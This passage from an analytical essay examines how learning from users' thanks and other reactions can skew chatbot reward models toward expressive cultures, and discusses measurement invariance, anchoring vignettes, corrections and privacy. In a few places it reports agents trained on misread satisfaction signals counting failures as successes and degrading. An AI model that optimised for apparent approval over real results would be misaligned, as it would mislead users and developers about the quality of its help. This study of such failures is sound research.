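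Ryan and colleagues suggest that such questions never came up during training, so the reward model's preferences could not influence the chatbot. This is evidence against a simple version of the fourth premise, in which everything in a reward model passes to the policy. OpenAI's goblins did spread, but they appeared in answers during training, where the reward could reinforce them. If politeness habits led a reward model to favour a general tone, they would resemble the goblins more than the flags, because nearly every answer has a tone.

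The same study found that training widened gaps between varieties of English. The models had to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player describes the word to another. Before chatbot training, they guessed correctly 5% to 8% of the time, whether the players were American, Indian or Nigerian. Training on example answers raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 36 percentage points for American English, 28 for Nigerian and 20 for Indian. The largest gap between varieties grew from about 1% to 17.1%.

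Nearly all of that gap arose before preference training, which changed the results far less. The fact that a chatbot serves Americans best therefore does not prove that biased feedback is the cause. In addition, the preference data for three of the four chatbots came from GPT-4's judgements rather than people's.

Newer models still have gaps of this kind. Elle found that nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families were on average 3.1 percentage points less accurate when reasoning problems were in AAL. Adding random typing errors or translating the problems lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also did worse on AAL. Before any chatbot training, models in these families already predicted AAL text less well than mainstream English, so some of the disadvantage predates feedback.

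### Whose opinions score well

Ryan and colleagues asked what one reward model had learned about countries. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, asked a broader question about seven of them: whose answers to opinion surveys do their scores most resemble? The method turns a reward model's scores for the possible answers to a survey question into percentages, using

share of answer c = exp(score of c) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the answers.

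Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. Elle then measured how close such percentages were to those of each demographic group on 493 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans.

How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. But the ranking of groups by how closely they were matched was fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models. It was most stable for income (0.91) and much less stable for ethnicity (0.30). Reward models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, which would be unexpected if the models simply copied the views of educated annotators.

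The formula may explain some of this. Dividing the scores in the example by ten changes the percentages to 37%, 33% and 30%, but the reward model still ranks the answers in the same order. A reward model whose scores are close together will therefore seem to match any group whose members are evenly divided. The stable order of groups is a reason to look further at whom reward models represent, but it does not show that training served Southerners best.

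Elle also tried telling the reward models which group to represent, for example by adding a short description of someone in that group. This had almost no effect on whose opinions the models matched. Most of Elle's data dates from 2024, so the result needs checking on current models. If it holds, a developer can't rely on a line about the user's background to make a reward model judge as that user would.

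Averages can also conceal bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading reward models favoured text that contradicts stereotypes about race and religion, but favoured stereotypical text about gender and professions. These biases summed to nearly zero. The direction of the bias also differed between models, so a developer who found no bias in one reward model could not assume the same of its replacement.

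### From annotators to users

These results make it plausible that learning from user signals introduces a cultural skew. Groups rank answers somewhat differently, a model trained on one group's ratings can serve others less well, and reward models respond to dialect. But none of the studies varied how readily people say thanks, so the size of any skew from unequal expression remains unmeasured.

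User signals might reduce the existing skew. ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users are almost certainly more varied than HH's 115 annotators, and the reward models that Peng and colleagues trained did better with data from more users. But Kirk and colleagues describe the public collections of user-rated conversations, including WildChat, as coming from narrow communities, and Petrova and colleagues make a similar criticism of Chatbot Arena, whose voters choose to take part. Those collections grew out of research sites, so a popular app probably reaches a broader public, though it still gets reactions only from the users who choose to give them.

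In the worked case with warm and plain answers, group A made up half of the users but had 82% of the weight. If annotators had each compared both answers, then on those invented numbers, switching from annotators to users would reduce the skew only if group A had made up more than 82% of the annotators. A real developer may know who the annotators are, but would also need to know each group's expression gap to make this comparison.

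## How to test for the bias and correct it

A developer could measure expression gaps by recording how people react to a chatbot's answers and asking them separately whether those answers satisfied them. The chatbot may serve some groups worse than others, and people's private ratings also reflect cultural habits, both of which complicate the measurement.

### A study of the whole chain

Researchers would recruit speakers of, for example, Polish, Italian, Japanese, British English and African American Language (AAL), and let participants state their own group. Everyone would ask the chatbot for the same kinds of help, with results the researchers could check, such as whether a spreadsheet formula works. Each person would randomly receive a correct answer, one that missed part of the request, or a wrong one. The researchers would also vary whether the answer was warm or plain, because differences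 in how groups express satisfaction do harm only when the groups want different things.

Ordinary logs lack this control over quality. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), a study of tests for AI models, explains that the standard check for bias between groups requires matching them on the underlying trait, which is hard when language itself affects how well a model performs. For example, Polish users might thank a chatbot less because its Polish is worse. Native speakers would need to confirm that each version of an answer was equally good.

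Participants would reply to the answer however they liked, or not at all. Then, on a separate page, they would say whether it had met their needs. The rating would come second because asking for it first could prompt people to say thanks. The page should be in the participant's own language, since Harzing's studies found smaller differences between countries when the questionnaire was in English.

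These records would show how often each group says thanks after satisfying and unsatisfying answers. The difference between the two rates is the group's expression gap. Annotators from the same group would also label the replies, to distinguish what people expressed from what the satisfaction reader detected. The sample needed is large but manageable. If a group says thanks after 5% of satisfying answers and 1% of unsatisfying ones, estimating its gap to within 0.01 takes about 2,300 answers of each kind, and more if the same people supply several.

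The researchers would then train one reward model on the natural reactions and another on the private judgements. The first model would be biased if its rankings matched the expressive group's private judgements better than the quiet group's. To check that unequal expression was the cause, they could train a third model after randomly deleting some of the expressive group's thanks until the two gaps matched. In the worked case with warm and plain answers, they would keep two in nine of group A's thanks. They would also train a control model after deleting the same number of thanks at random from everyone. If only the targeted deletion moved the quiet group's favourites up the ranking, that would directly support the fourth premise.

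The last step would be to train a chatbot with each reward model and have new people from every group compare the results side by side.

### When equal satisfaction gives unequal signals

Psychologists would describe this as a test of measurement invariance. A measure is invariant if people with the same level of some quality get the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to. Meredith's 1993 definition, quoted in *Position* (2025), a paper on giving human tests to AI, is

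F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where X is the score, ξ is the underlying quality, y is a level of that quality, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. Here X would be a user's thanks and ξ the user's satisfaction. When a single question or signal fails the test, researchers call it differential item functioning. The term comes from educational testing, where it describes a question that equally able students have unequal chances of answering correctly.

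The invented figures below show why the comparison has to hold satisfaction constant. The last two columns give two possible explanations for the same low rate of thanks.

| | Group A | Group B, if badly served | Group B, if reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the answer | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Say thanks when satisfied | 20% | 20% | 11% |
| Say thanks when not satisfied | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Say thanks overall | 16.4% | 9.2% | 9.2% |

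Only the reserved group shows differential item functioning. The badly served group says thanks less often because it gets good help less often, so a developer who scaled up its thanks to match group A's would make a 40% success rate look like 80%.

Some uses do not require full invariance. Metric invariance, a weaker form, requires only that a given rise in satisfaction changes the score by the same amount in every group, even if the groups start from different levels. For thanks, that amount is the expression gap, so equal gaps are enough for comparing two answers to the same prompt. Using a single cut-off for all prompts also requires equal starting levels.

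Researchers already run such tests on surveys about AI. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) used questionnaires in two languages to measure how willing people were to let AI agents act for them in online dating. Two of the seven questions, both about receiving approaches rather than making them, worked differently in the two versions. The paper recommends testing and setting thresholds separately in each market, which would be sensible for satisfaction scores too.

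### Making private ratings comparable

Private ratings are subject to response styles, which could distort the study meant to reveal the bias. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, cite Amartya Sen's example of two Indian states whose health would be ranked in the wrong order by self-reports. Kerala has the highest literacy and longevity of any Indian state but also the highest rate of self-reported illness, while Bihar, with poor medical facilities, has one of the lowest.

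One remedy is to show participants a second answer after they have replied to the first, and ask which they prefer. A habit of rating generously or harshly then cancels out, because it applies to both answers. But a choice between two answers doesn't show whether either was satisfactory, which researchers need to know to calculate an expression gap.

Anchoring vignettes can help test for this bias. Participants rate their own experience, then use the same scale to rate several short descriptions of other people's experiences. In a chatbot study, one vignette might describe a user who asks for three hotels near a station and gets two. Because everyone rates the same vignettes, differences in those ratings show how people use the scale differently.

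The simplest adjustment places each person's own rating among their vignette ratings. With three vignettes there are seven positions: below the lowest, equal to it, between the lowest and the middle one, and so on. Suppose one person rates the vignettes 4, 7 and 10 and their own answer 9, while another rates the vignettes 3, 5 and 8 and their own answer 7. Both place their own answer between the second and third vignettes, so both get a 5 out of 7, although their raw scores differ by two points.

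King and colleagues' method assumes that people judge the vignettes by the standard they apply to themselves, and that everyone sees the same level of quality in each description. The second assumption could easily fail in a chatbot study, for example if some participants found unrequested advice generous and others found it intrusive. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions with people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. Both failed in comparisons between countries, although the second held within some countries.

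Vignettes also make surveys longer and more tiring, according to Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), who tried pictures as an alternative to text in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* reports that some people give two vignettes the same rating or put them in an unexpected order, which makes those people's own position harder to determine.

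A simpler addition is to ask users whether the answer was better than expected, as expected or worse, and use their replies to recalibrate the scores. Moss recommends this to companies that have no ratings of their competitors. This method assumes that users everywhere have the same expectations, which is doubtful when chatbots have served some languages badly for years.

*Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) points out that treating everyone's ratings as if they were on one scale assumes that we can compare satisfaction between people, which many theorists dispute. Researchers can still check whether imperfect measures agree. If a group said thanks less often among people whose formulas worked, among those with the same vignette-adjusted rating, and among those who had preferred the answer they got, response style would be unlikely to explain all three results.

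### Comparing answers within one person

Asking users to choose between two answers is the best-understood correction, because both the theory of comparisons and Harzing's work on ranking support it. But the company has to generate two answers and the user has to read both, and people will tolerate that more readily for a recipe than for a long report. The method also works poorly for tasks a chatbot carries out, such as booking a flight.

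A developer might try to avoid this cost by comparing a user's spontaneous reactions to different answers in one conversation, and treating a thanked answer as better than one that met with silence. This does not equalise the weights. Suppose a user says thanks with probability a after a satisfying answer and b after an unsatisfying one. The comparison favours the satisfying answer with probability a(1 − b) and the unsatisfying one with probability b(1 − a). The difference is

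a(1 − b) − b(1 − a) = a − b,

which is the expression gap again. A quiet user's silence after both answers tells the developer nothing about which was better, even though the same person produced both silences.

### Subtracting a user's usual level

Developers can also score each reaction relative to that user's average. The table uses the rates of thanks from the worked case with warm and plain answers, and assumes both groups are satisfied with 75% of their answers.

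| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average signal per answer | 0.155 | 0.040 |
| Satisfying answer, minus the average | +0.045 | +0.010 |
| Unsatisfying answer, minus the average | −0.135 | −0.030 |
| Difference between the two | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Difference divided by the spread of signals | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Subtraction removes the difference in base rate, since both groups now average zero. It would correct the error of rating warm replies higher only because the more expressive group received more of them. But group A's preferences still count 4.5 times as much as group B's. Dividing by the standard deviation of each group's signals, as survey researchers often do, reduces the ratio to about 2.4.

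Moss warns that standardising this way can remove true differences between countries. That does little harm when the developer is choosing between two answers to one prompt, but it would invalidate a comparison of how well the chatbot serves each group.

The method also needs a long record of each user. Someone in group B says thanks about twice in 50 answers, and an average based on two events is very uncertain. Someone who uses the chatbot only a few times has no usual level to subtract.

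### Dividing by the expression gap

To equalise the weights themselves, a developer has to divide by the gap:

corrected signal = (signal − b) ÷ (a − b).

When thanks are recorded as 1 and silence as 0, this averages out to the share of people an answer satisfied. In the worked example, it restores the correct scores of 75% for the plain answer and 65% for the warm one.

Machine-learning researchers developed the same correction for data with wrong labels. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes a 2013 version by Natarajan and colleagues, which divides by one minus the sum of the two error rates. If we treat silence from a satisfied user and thanks from an unsatisfied user as the two errors, their rates are 1 − a and b, so the divisor is a − b.

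The correction adds noise. It turns one "thank you" from group A into a signal of 5.4 and one from group B into 24.75, so a few sarcastic or careless thanks from group B could change a result. To estimate the share of people satisfied by an answer with a standard error of 5 percentage points, a developer would need about 1,600 records from group A and 9,600 from group B. *Robust Deep Ordinal Regression Under Label Noise* (2019) tested the method on graded labels and also found that the method needed comparatively large samples. On the paper's largest dataset, training on corrected noisy labels worked as well as training on clean ones.

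That test used known error rates, but *Peer Loss Functions* calls having to know them the main practical bottleneck. For satisfaction, developers would have to estimate them with something like the study above. The correction is most sensitive to estimation errors for groups with the smallest gaps. If a very courteous group's true gap is 0.02 and the developer estimates 0.01, the correction gives its preferences twice the weight they should have.

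A partial correction may be safer. In the worked case, multiplying group B's signals by 1.6 is enough to put the plain answer ahead, and it adds far less noise than multiplying them by the full 4.5. A developer could cap the weights like this and accept some remaining bias.

### Checking the satisfaction reader in each language

Some of the gap comes from the software that reads satisfaction rather than from the users, and a developer can reduce that part without changing any weights. To check for it, the developer can compare the software's labels with users' private reports in each language, counting missed approval, missed complaints and reversed labels separately. Measuring an error rate of about 10% to within 3 points takes roughly 400 messages of each kind per language.

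An early version of the reader in *Learning through Discernment* mistook 15.8% of simulated users' give-ups and polite complaints for success. A later version first checked whether the message gave a clear verdict on the result, and that error fell to 1.0%. But the share of plain acceptances it recognised also fell, from 70% to 59%.

Small shopping agents trained on the stricter reader's verdicts learned from only 10% to 13% of their successful attempts. In four of five trials, the agent scored between 53 and 60 out of 100 after two weeks, close to an agent trained on true outcomes. By day 60, those four agents had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though few of their training examples were failures. The cause is unknown, but the shortage of examples may have contributed.

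Strictness could also make the cultural bias worse, because a reader that counts only clear verdicts will discard more messages from people who consider it polite to hint. After any such change, developers should measure the expression gap for each group again, as well as the overall error rate.

A reader that passes its test in one setting may fail in another. The same project retrained the early version nine times, leaving out one type of task each time, and tested it on the missing type. Depending on the type, it misclassified between 0.5% and 8.1% of negative reactions as approval, against a target of 3%. The experiment varied tasks rather than languages, but it gives reason to expect that a reader tuned on English will need testing on Polish.

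### Learning what each user wants

Training on the content of complaints, as *WildFeedback* does, makes tone matter less. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined this with rewards fitted to the individual and called the method Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. They found that users retried a request and included some feedback in 26.5% of WildChat user messages, but gave positive feedback in only 1.25%.

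First, a language model reads a user's past messages and lists up to five points about how that user likes to be answered. Jin and colleagues call this list a persona. When the user has asked for a change, the model rewrites its answer accordingly, and training teaches it to prefer the rewrite to the original. When the user hasn't asked for a change, the model writes 64 answers, and a reward model given the persona picks the best and the worst as a training pair.

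A language model acting as judge compared the trained models' answers with ChatGPT's originals. The model trained on personal rewards won 61.0% of comparisons on fit with the user's persona, while one trained on the same prompts with a general reward won 52.7%. In a small study, ten people judged 50 answers each and preferred the personally trained model to the same model before that training 74% of the time.

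This method could reduce cultural bias because it can give plain answers to a user who wants them, even when most users want warm ones. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% seemed to prefer a serious tone and 4.9% a casual one, so a single reward pooled across users would mostly serve the majority. The method also needs no ethnic or national labels. Elle found that describing a demographic group to a reward model barely changed whose opinions it matched. A persona may work better because it lists preferences that can be checked against an answer, such as a liking for statistics.

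But Jin and colleagues excluded prompts in languages other than English, kept only users with at least three conversations, and used a language model to select those who gave "meaningful feedback". Such rules leave out the people most at risk when some users express satisfaction less openly than others. A reserved user who never asks for changes also gives the model little to base a persona on.

The rewrites also needed filtering. When Jin and colleagues trained on all of them, the score simulating users' overall judgement rose by only 2.5 points. When they used a reward model to discard poor rewrites, it rose by 23.4 points. Some user feedback was harmful or inconsistent, so some filter is necessary. But if the reward model already undervalues what one group likes, it will discard that group's rewrites as poor.

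### Using results instead of reactions

Users' manners matter much less when a developer can check whether the help worked, for example by seeing whether code passes its tests or a customer keeps a purchase. In *Learning through Discernment*, shopping agents trained on true outcomes rose from 13 points to about 62 within a week and stayed there.

The same experiments included a customer-service task in which simulated customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking. They thanked the agent sincerely and the reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as successes were failures. After 30 days, the larger of the two models tested completed 4% of its test tasks, down from 23%. Interpreting politeness more accurately could not have prevented this, because the customers did not know whether their booking had been changed.

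Training on true outcomes did not always help either. In customer service, the larger model trained this way fell from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of its successful examples came from airline tasks, which were easier for it, and its performance on other tasks declined. The tests were small and each condition had only three trials, so this result is only suggestive, but it points to a risk for groups of users. If one group mostly asks for code and another mostly asks for personal advice, a system that learns from checkable results will learn far more from the first group.

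Results also measure whether a response helped the user rather than whether the user was satisfied. A formula can work even if the user finds the explanation condescending, so a developer who cares about tone will still need people's opinions.

### Asking users directly

Feedback buttons give people a standard way to respond, but few use them. In the developer tool studied in *Reading Between the Lines*, users clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on about 200 of 36,000 turns. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, an October 2026 study with the shopping company eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues investigated how to improve such tools. They inspected 40 products, had 24 eBay staff evaluate some of the feedback tools, and tested their own design with 13 eBay users in the United States.

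Eight of the products had no way to give feedback. The others almost always prompted users for negative feedback, but prompted them for positive feedback less often or in less detail. This could affect groups unequally, since a form that mainly prompts for complaints collects little from people who dislike complaining.

Frik and colleagues recommend visible thumbs up and down, followed by six to eight preset reasons and a box for comments, all optional. They found that buttons were harder to find when users had to press and hold a message, which is how people gave hearts to Meta's chatbot. Their testers preferred thumbs to five stars, but some looked elsewhere when they wanted to report something serious. Preset reasons might particularly help people who find it rude to write a complaint, because tapping "Left out important info" is less confrontational than writing it, but the researchers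 didn't test this.

Even a better form collects opinions only from people who choose to fill it in. Asking a random sample of users after a random sample of answers would give everyone the same chance of being asked and show which groups decline. But it would also interrupt people, and their replies would still reflect response styles. Direct questions may therefore be most useful for calibrating other signals. A few thousand replies per language could be used to estimate expression gaps and check the satisfaction reader.

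### Objections to using group labels

Several of these corrections require a developer to know which group a user belongs to. Guessing ethnicity or culture from someone's writing is intrusive, particularly when the person asked for help with something unrelated, such as a spreadsheet. A stored guess could leak, or a company could reuse it for advertising. Frik and colleagues suggest collecting demographic information from people who give feedback, to help control for a skewed sample, but note that privacy preferences may differ between cultures.

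Using group labels also risks stereotyping. Suppose a developer divides everyone in group B's signals by the group's average gap of 0.04. A demonstrative member whose own gap is 0.18 would get 4.5 times the intended weight, and an unusually reserved member would still get too little. And if a fifth of the people labelled B really belong to group A, the measured gap rises to 0.068, and true members of group B get only 59% of the weight they should.

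The most practical approach is to use group labels for testing and avoid them in training where possible. Paid volunteers can state their own language, dialect and background for a study, and the developer can then choose a method that works well for all of them without labelling anyone else. Developers can use side-by-side choices, checkable results and the content of complaints without group labels. Language is a less sensitive label than ethnicity, and a chatbot has to recognise it anyway, but labelling by language would still group Germans writing in English with Canadians.

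Personal profiles avoid ethnic categories but raise a privacy problem, because they depend on keeping and analysing a user's past conversations. Jin and colleagues leave privacy-preserving personalisation to future work. Developers could let users read, correct and delete their profiles, and the corrections would also reveal when a model had misclassified politeness as a preference.

The other main objection is that a correction may erase real differences in taste. If Italians thank a chatbot for warm answers because they like warm answers, making their reactions resemble everyone else's would discard useful information. This is a good argument against forcing groups to have equal rates of thanks or equal average scores. It is a weaker argument against dividing by a properly measured expression gap, which changes how strongly a group's preference counts but not its direction.

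Whether to count each person's satisfaction equally is then an ethical choice, because equal weights ignore how much people care about an answer. But leaving the reactions uncorrected is also a choice about weights, and it gives more influence to people who were raised to say thank you when pleased and keep quiet when not.
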